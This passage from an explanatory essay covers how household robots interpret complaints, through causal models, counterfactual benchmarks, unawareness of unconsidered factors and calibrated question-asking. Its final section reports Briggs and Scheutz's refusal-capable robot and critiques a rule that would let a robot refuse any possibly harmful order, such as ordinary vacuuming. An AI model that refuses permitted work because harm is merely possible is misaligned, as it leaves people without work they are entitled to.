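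Such questions have no single right answer, so Wang and colleagues scored the explanations. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, broke each answer into causal steps and checked whether the text supported each one. It also graded the answer against a list of requirements for that question, such as keeping to the premise and covering the main mechanisms. The final score is the average of the two results. The last two columns of the table cover only weak answers, those scoring below 60.

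| Model | Final score out of 100 | Weak answers that drifted from the premise | Weak answers with a gap in the causal chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.6 | 14.5% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1 | 30.3% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3 | 38.8% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.1 | 35.5% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 52.3 | 38.8% | 59.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.0 | 38.6% | 66.5% |

Drifting from the premise is the more worrying failure for a household robot. If the owner has bought a silent vacuum cleaner, a robot that drifts will go back to treating it as loud. Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies that found the same tendency when a counterfactual premise conflicts with what a model learned in training.

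The scores do not measure how often a robot would misread a complaint. Tracing the effects of a world without smartphones takes many more steps than connecting a blender with someone sleeping, and an answer can lose points for being incomplete even if nothing in it is wrong. The check on causal steps measures whether the answer supports them, not whether they are true. The judge comes from the same company as the winning model, which could have biased the scores in that model's favour, although the final scores correlated with human judgements at 0.83, compared with 0.94 between human judges.

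Understanding a complaint also requires a model to assign responsibility roughly as people do. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with stories from 24 cognitive science papers on how people judge who or what caused an outcome, or whether an action was morally acceptable. Newer models agreed with people more often overall, but they weighted the factors that influence human judgements differently. The models tested are now several generations old, but the method remains useful because it can reveal when a model reaches the same verdict as people for different reasons. Such a model may disagree with its owner in the next case.

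### Looking for a model of the situation inside the network

Researchers can also examine the network itself. Richens and Everitt discuss a 2022 experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a GPT model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and the model developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even if it was unlike any in the training data. The network was therefore using the representation to choose moves, which is how a causal model would behave.

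An equivalent experiment on a household robot would find the part of the network that represents the owner as asleep, change it to "awake" and see whether the robot starts vacuuming. Richens and colleagues, comparing their method with such studies, distinguish representing the current situation from predicting how it will change. A network might represent that the owner is asleep and the vacuum cleaner is on without representing that the vacuum cleaner will soon wake the owner.

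They also warn that researchers who train a separate program to find a representation in a network may not be able to tell whether the knowledge was in the network or in their program. But examining the network can reveal knowledge that doesn't show in behaviour. A robot may have an accurate model of the house and still plan badly, so it would seem from its choices to know less than it does.

### Can a model learn causes from text?

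The argument that a language model cannot have a causal model starts from the causal hierarchy theorem, which Richens and Everitt compare with their own result. According to this theorem, data from observation alone are almost never enough to determine what would happen under an intervention. A language model has been trained on text about vacuum cleaners but has never switched one off to see whether somebody sleeps longer. It might have learned only which words tend to occur together. "Vacuum cleaner" probably appears near "carpet" more often than near "asleep", and neither frequency shows whether running a vacuum cleaner would wake somebody.

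In 2023, Emre Kıcıman, Robert Ness and colleagues reported that language models had achieved the best results on some tests of causal reasoning. The same year, Matej Zečević and colleagues objected that such models might be "causal parrots", which can talk about causes without having a causal model.

The reply is that text contains more than observations. A parent who writes that the baby slept through the night once they moved the washing machine is reporting an intervention and its result. Manuals explain why motors are loud, and people argue in print about what would have happened if they had acted differently. The causal hierarchy theorem does not rule out learning from such reports, because it concerns a learner with only observational data.

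This reply is convincing for common mechanisms. People have run the relevant experiments with vacuum cleaners and sleepers many times and written about many of them. But a model could learn from these accounts that vacuuming wakes people without learning that the noise is what wakes them. In an ordinary house, a robot that knew only that vacuuming wakes people would interpret complaints about vacuuming as well as one that also knew why. The two would differ only if the vacuum were quiet or something else made the noise.

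Richens and Everitt's theorem makes this a question about performance, because a robot that copes with every change to the house must have the causal knowledge, wherever it came from. So if text leaves the causal structure undetermined, a robot trained only on text must fail after some change.

### Testing a robot in an altered house

Researchers could settle much of the dispute by changing how a household works and checking whether the robot then interprets the same complaint differently. Suppose the robot vacuums the landing at five in the morning with the landing light on. The owner wakes behind a closed, solid bedroom door and says, "You shouldn't have woken me up." The next morning the landing is dirty again, and the robot can see well enough to vacuum without the light.

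| House | What is different | What the robot should do while the owner sleeps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing | Not vacuum, but use the light if needed |
| Swapped | Vacuum cleaners are silent and lights hum loudly | Vacuum with the light off |
| Green | The vacuum cleaner is bright green | Not vacuum, but use the light if needed |
| Earplugs | The owner hears nothing, and the bedroom door is made of glass | Vacuum with the light off |

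The swapped house changes what causes noise, and the house with earplugs changes what can wake the owner. The green house is a control to detect a robot that abandons its usual behaviour whenever a description contains something odd. Researchers should describe the changes to some robots and let others discover them with a microphone, because following a stated premise is easier than noticing that a usual assumption is false.

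The robot should then face a task that nobody has connected with the complaint. If the owner of the swapped house has left medicine in the refrigerator for a guest, opening the door will switch on the refrigerator light, which hums. A robot that had learned only to leave the landing light off would open the door, while one that had understood why the light was a problem would wait or briefly unplug the refrigerator first.

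Watching the robot in ordinary houses cannot replace this test. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* shows that even if we assume an agent is competent, we can generally infer from its past behaviour only a range of values it might assign to each option in a changed environment. Sometimes this is enough to rule out an action, but often several remain possible.

A robot that refuses to vacuum in the swapped house may still know which machines are loud there, so researchers should ask it that separately. If it names the vacuum cleaner, it has stopped following the premise of the swap. If it correctly names the lights, it has the causal knowledge but did not use it to interpret the complaint.

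## What should a robot do about factors nobody has considered?

Suppose the robot has learned the right lesson from the complaint. At five one morning, it cleans the landing in quiet mode without waking its owner. When it finishes, its software sends "Cleaning complete" to the phone on the bedside table, and the chime wakes the owner. Neither the programmers who added the message nor the owner had considered that it could wake someone, and the seven-variable model has no variable for a phone.

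A causal model, a list of possible meanings and a penalty for waking the owner help only if somebody, or the robot itself, has thought of the phone. Large trained models may do better, because people have written a lot about phones going off at night.

### No list of conditions is complete

John McCarthy, in *Circumscription* (1980), called this difficulty the qualification problem. A rowing boat can be used to cross a river only if its oars and rowlocks are present, unbroken and the right size for each other. We can go on adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and somebody will still think of another. The rule "Quiet mode lets the owner sleep" has the same problem. It holds only if the dog doesn't bark at the robot, the robot doesn't bump the bed, and no floorboard squeaks.

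McCarthy illustrates the problem with an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. The cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. An uncooperative solver proposes walking to a bridge half a mile upstream, since the puzzle doesn't say there isn't one. After the questioner rules out bridges, the solver proposes a helicopter. When he hears the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it.

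McCarthy's remedy, circumscription, starts from the rule that a boat can cross the river unless something prevents it. The program then assumes that the only obstacles are those that follow from the facts it has. The robot could likewise assume that quiet mode is safe unless it knows of something that makes the mode unsafe.

This lets the robot get on with its work, but it would not have prevented the chime, because none of the robot's facts implied that a phone would ring. McCarthy accepts that the method only produces conjectures. Everybody agrees that nothing unmentioned matters in a puzzle, but on a real riverbank that assumption is a hypothesis, and a cautious program might look for more facts before acting on it.

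Alternatively, a robot could give every unlikely obstacle a small probability, but it cannot do this for a chime that it does not represent. McCarthy also objects that people settle on the normal picture, without bridges or sea monsters, before they consider such possibilities or how likely they are. The robot could reserve some probability for "something else", but it would have little basis for choosing the figure.

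### Uncertainty and unawareness

A robot that is uncertain about the phone has a variable for it but does not know the value, so it can check whether the sound is on, ask, or allow for both cases. If the robot is unaware of the phone, it has no such variable and therefore nothing to check. Snider and Franke point out that an ordinary causal model does not distinguish an agent who has considered and dismissed a factor from one who has never thought of it.

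They therefore describe an agent's state of mind in two parts. The first is the set of causal models that the agent believes might be true. The second is the awareness partition, which sorts all the models into groups whose members the agent cannot tell apart. The agent notices its uncertainty only if the models it believes possible fall into more than one group.

Their example is again the sentence "If Alex buys a turtle, Charlie will be upset." They add two models to the direct link and the three other connections described earlier, for a total of six. One new model connects the purchase to Charlie's mood through two intermediate factors, and the other leaves them unconnected. Three hearers all accept the sentence but respond differently.

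| Hearer | Response | Models the hearer believes possible | How the hearer groups them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical Sam | Asks how the purchase would upset Charlie | All except "unconnected" and "direct" | In several groups, so Sam knows there is something to find out |
| Naïve Nat | Accepts the statement | Only "direct" | In one group with every other connected model, so Nat sees nothing to ask |
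| Guessing Gal | Asks whether Charlie would be jealous | The two with intermediate factors | In two groups, few enough for Gal to guess |

Nat is not necessarily narrow-minded, because someone with all of Sam's beliefs who lumped the models together would respond the same way. The hearers' beliefs alone therefore don't explain why only some of them ask questions.

Suppose the owner, woken by the phone's chime, says, "You woke me up again." A robot like Nat apologises and stops using quiet mode, even though quiet mode didn't wake the owner. A robot like Gal asks whether it was the motor. A robot like Sam asks, "How did I wake you?" None of the three represents the phone, so none can ask about it, but Sam's question is the most likely to lead the owner to mention it. A robot can ask that question as long as it knows that its cleaning might wake somebody in more than one way.

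Snider and Franke include inattention as well as ignorance. For example, people treat an alarm clock as a single thing until a conversation turns to its mechanism. If a language model's answers would readily include the fact that phones wake people, but its plan leaves this out, the model temporarily behaves like Nat. Its designers could prompt it before each job to list what else might disturb a sleeper. The same prompt would not help the seven-variable model, which has no further knowledge to draw on.

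Owners can be unaware of relevant factors too. Someone who has never heard of quiet mode and says "No vacuuming before nine" has not rejected quiet vacuuming, and may not have an opinion about it yet. The robot should tell them about quiet mode at a sensible hour instead of trying to infer their preference.

Snider and Franke suggest that people accept a new possibility more easily than a contradiction of something they explicitly believe. A new possibility that conflicts with an unspoken assumption, such as that all vacuum cleaners are loud, should be harder to accept than the first but easier than the second. They have not tested this prediction. Their model describes one agent at one moment, so it does not yet explain how a remark makes a listener aware of something new.

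### Revising a causal model after a surprise

Sometimes events reveal what nobody thought to mention. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, describe an agent that assigns probabilities to several causal models, acts, observes the result and revises its beliefs in three steps:

1. It discards every model under which the observation was impossible.
2. It adjusts the probabilities of the remaining models according to how well they predicted the observation.
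3. If no model remains, it switches to a reserve set of beliefs.

In their first example, a colonial governor in India pays a bounty for dead cobras. He rates the snake population from 0 to 2 and loses 2 points for each unit, plus 1 point if he pays the bounty. Without a bounty, the population is 1 and his total is −2. With one, he expects hunters to reduce the population to 0, for a total of −1. But people breed cobras to collect the money, and some escape. The population rises to 2 and his total falls to −5. The governor's model cannot explain this, so he adopts a reserve model that includes breeding, and he cancels the bounty.

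The reserve model already contains the missing factor because Halpern and colleagues put it there. They intend the reserve beliefs to describe how the agent would react, not what it has in mind beforehand. A robot whose reserve beliefs included phones could therefore recover from the chime in the same way, but the theory does not explain how a robot would think of phones on its own.

A surprise may also never come. In another example, a tribe prays before every sunrise because its members believe that the sun would not rise otherwise. They never skip a day, so they never see the evidence that would correct them. Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state. A robot that took the original complaint to mean "never vacuum upstairs" could end up in the same position. It would stay downstairs every morning, the owner would sleep as it expected, and it would never discover that quiet mode would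 have been fine.

Another weakness of the vacuum model is that its variable for other noise (O) can explain any awakening. If the chime wakes a sleeping owner on five mornings in a row, the robot can attribute each awakening to a passing lorry. If there is other noise on one morning in ten, the chance of it on all five mornings is 1 in 100,000. Because that chance is not zero, a robot with only this model never reaches the third step. Its designers would have to decide how unlikely a run of events must be before the robot doubts its model.

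Halpern and colleagues also show that a robot may never settle on one model. Suppose the phone wakes the owner on half of all mornings, so the owner gets to sleep on only 50% of them, whichever end of the landing the robot starts at. The robot believes that starting at one end lets the owner sleep on 75% of mornings and starting at the other on only 50%, but it does not know which end is better. While it starts at the left, its results match the model in which the right is better, so it switches. Its results then favour the left, and it goes on switching forever. Any single morning's result is possible under both models, so nothing prompts the robot to look for a third.

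An agent can at least allow for the possibility that its beliefs are incomplete. Halpern and colleagues represent this with two extra quantities, the chance ξ that an action will lead to a surprise and the agent's guess v* at what a surprise would be worth:

value of an action = ξ × v* + (1 − ξ) × value according to present beliefs

They discuss surprises mainly as chances to learn, but a surprise near a sleeper is more likely to be unwelcome. Suppose cleaning with a new attachment is worth 1 by the robot's present beliefs, and the robot sets v* at −10. If it puts the chance of a surprise at 0.2, the value is −1.2, and the robot should try the attachment at another time. After many uneventful afternoons, it might lower the chance to 0.02, which raises the value to 0.78, and it can go ahead. The robot needs a reasonable estimate of how often something goes wrong, but it does not have to know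 what that might be.

### Deciding when to ask

If somebody is awake, the robot can ask them. A robot that asks about everything is a nuisance, however, and one that relies on a language model's confidence may ask too rarely. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed a method called KnowNo to find a balance. One of their examples is a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. KnowNo works as follows:

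1. A language model suggests four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here".
2. The language model gives each choice a probability.
3. The program keeps every choice whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one choice remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, sets the threshold using scenarios where people have already marked the right answer. In the simplest version, suppose the designers have nine such scenarios and want the right answer to survive the third step at least 80% of the time. They rank the probabilities the model gave to the right answers and use the eighth highest, say 0.4, as the threshold. If the model later gives quiet vacuuming 0.5 and sweeping 0.42, the robot asks because both are above the threshold, but if it gives them 0.75 and 0.15,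 the robot vacuums because only vacuuming is.

The guarantee holds even if the language model's probabilities are badly off, because the threshold allows for the model's past mistakes. When the probabilities are poor, the robot asks more questions. Ren and colleagues calibrated the method on 400 scenarios. In simulations and on real robots, it reached the chosen success rates with 10–24% less human help than the methods they compared it with.

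The guarantee applies on average across scenarios like those used for calibration, not to each morning. It also assumes that people answer the robot's questions correctly. The fifth choice helps when the person answering knows of an option that the robot missed. But it would not have helped with the chime. The people marking the answers probably would have approved "vacuum in quiet mode" without thinking of the phone either, so the robot could meet its 80% target and still wake its owner.

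KnowNo also treats a dirty floor and a broken microwave as equally bad mistakes. *AmbiK* (2025), a collection of ambiguous kitchen tasks, mentions a 2024 extension that accounts for the risk of a wrong choice.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out any plan it chooses. The robot generates ten possible movements and predicts the result of each. A vision-language model then compares descriptions of the results with the instruction and may answer "none of the above". If one movement remains after calibration, the robot performs it. If several possibilities remain, it asks. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to guide its arm and learns from the correction.

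An instruction used by Yuan and colleagues shows how a model can overlook a factor. A person asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their "dominant hand". If all ten candidate movements put the block in the right-hand hole, the model tends to choose that hole and ignore the possibility that the person is left-handed. Yuan and colleagues therefore have the model list what the person might mean before showing it how well each movement fits. This improved the balance between catching the right answer and asking too often. Having the model reason step by step often made it find ambiguity everywhere and ask almost every time.

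On a real robot arm, clarification raised the success rate on ambiguous instructions by 15%, according to the paper's results section, although the introduction gives a 30% improvement over uncalibrated methods. Each test used only 20 ambiguous instructions, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

Other recent work examines what a robot should ask and whether it will detect that it needs to ask. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) chooses questions that distinguish well between the possible objects and are easy to answer, because a confused answer leads to more questions. In *Take That for Me* (2025), the robot first tries to identify the object and asks only if it fails. *CLARA* (2026) found that vision-language models overestimate how well they understand vague commands unless they are guided to seek clarification,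 though its tests did not involve robots working in the real world.

### Checking without waking anyone

If the robot asks a question aloud at five in the morning, it could cause the problem the owner complained about. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, describe earlier work in which an agent weighs its uncertainty about the user's goals against the drawbacks and benefits of each action. A robot can use the same approach to decide whether to act, wait, ask or look.

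Suppose a clean floor is worth 1 point, waking somebody subtracts 10, and there is a 0.3 chance that someone is asleep and would wake if the robot vacuumed. The robot could look through the open bedroom door with its camera. This check is silent and always right, but it uses time and battery power worth 0.2 points. Asking aloud also uses 0.2 points' worth and wakes anyone the vacuuming would, after which the robot might as well clean.

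| Option | Someone would wake (0.3) | Nobody would wake (0.7) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum now | −9 | 1 | −2 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check silently, then vacuum only if it is safe | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Ask aloud, then vacuum | −9.2 | 0.8 | −2.2 |

The silent check is the best option, and asking aloud is even worse than vacuuming without asking. If p is the chance that somebody would wake, checking is worth (1 − p) − 0.2, while vacuuming at once is worth 1 − 10p. Checking is best when p is between about 0.02 and 0.8. Below that range the robot should vacuum at once, and above it the robot should wait.

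Even if the check missed one sleeper in ten, its expected value would fall from 0.5 to 0.23, which is still better than waiting. The robot could also ask the evening before, when a question is little trouble and wakes nobody. *Grounding Robot Plans from Natural Language Instructions with Incomplete World Knowledge* (2018) treated exploring and talking to a person as alternative ways for a robot to fill gaps in its knowledge.

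None of this helps with the phone if the robot believes quiet vacuuming cannot wake anybody. It then sets p to 0, so a check would lose it 0.2 points and could not change its decision. A robot that is unaware of a factor therefore has no reason to look for it. The cobra governor likewise saw no point in experimenting, because he was certain his model was right.

A better precaution is to watch for the outcome rather than for each possible cause. A robot that stops as soon as the owner stirs can react to a squeaky board or a barking dog without having considered either. Stopping wouldn't help with the chime, which sounds after the cleaning is over and wakes the owner at once. But the robot could first do the job while the owner is awake, then ask whether anything would have disturbed their sleep.

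### A robot that refused to walk off a table

Sometimes the robot knows something the speaker has missed. In Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”*, Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz imagine an owner who tells a household robot to pour the olive oil, thinking it has reached the dining table. The robot is still in the kitchen and pours the oil onto a hot stove.

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, built a robot that can object to such orders. Before obeying, it checks whether it knows how to do what the person wants, is physically able to do it, can do it now, is obliged to by its relationship to the person, and would break any rule of conduct by doing it. One of its rules permits it to refuse anything that might cause harm.

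In the demonstration, a small humanoid robot stands near the edge of a table and a person tells it to walk forward. Its sonar detects no surface ahead, so it refuses and gives that reason. The person repeats the order, and the robot objects that walking forward is unsafe. The person then promises to catch it and gives the order a third time. The robot walks off the edge, and the person catches it.

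The person used the same words each time, but the robot would have fallen if it had obeyed them before the promise, whereas afterwards someone would catch it. The robot's safety rule has the same form as McCarthy's rule about the boat. If there is no support ahead, walking forward may harm the robot unless there is an exception. The programmers did not have to list every exception in the rule, but the robot still had to recognise that being caught was one. Briggs and Scheutz do not explain how it did so, and they present the demonstration only as a proof of concept.

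The robot also could not tell whether the person would keep the promise. Briggs and Scheutz call it "credulous" and acknowledge that somebody could have tricked it into a damaging fall. Their rule about harm is also crude because it depends on whether harm is possible, not on how likely it is. Vacuuming might always wake somebody, so the rule would always permit a robot to refuse. In The Conversation, Scheutz's laboratory uses the example of a dog asleep behind a car, where the danger is clear enough for the rule to work well. On an ordinary morning, a robot deciding whether to vacuum would need a calculation like the one above.
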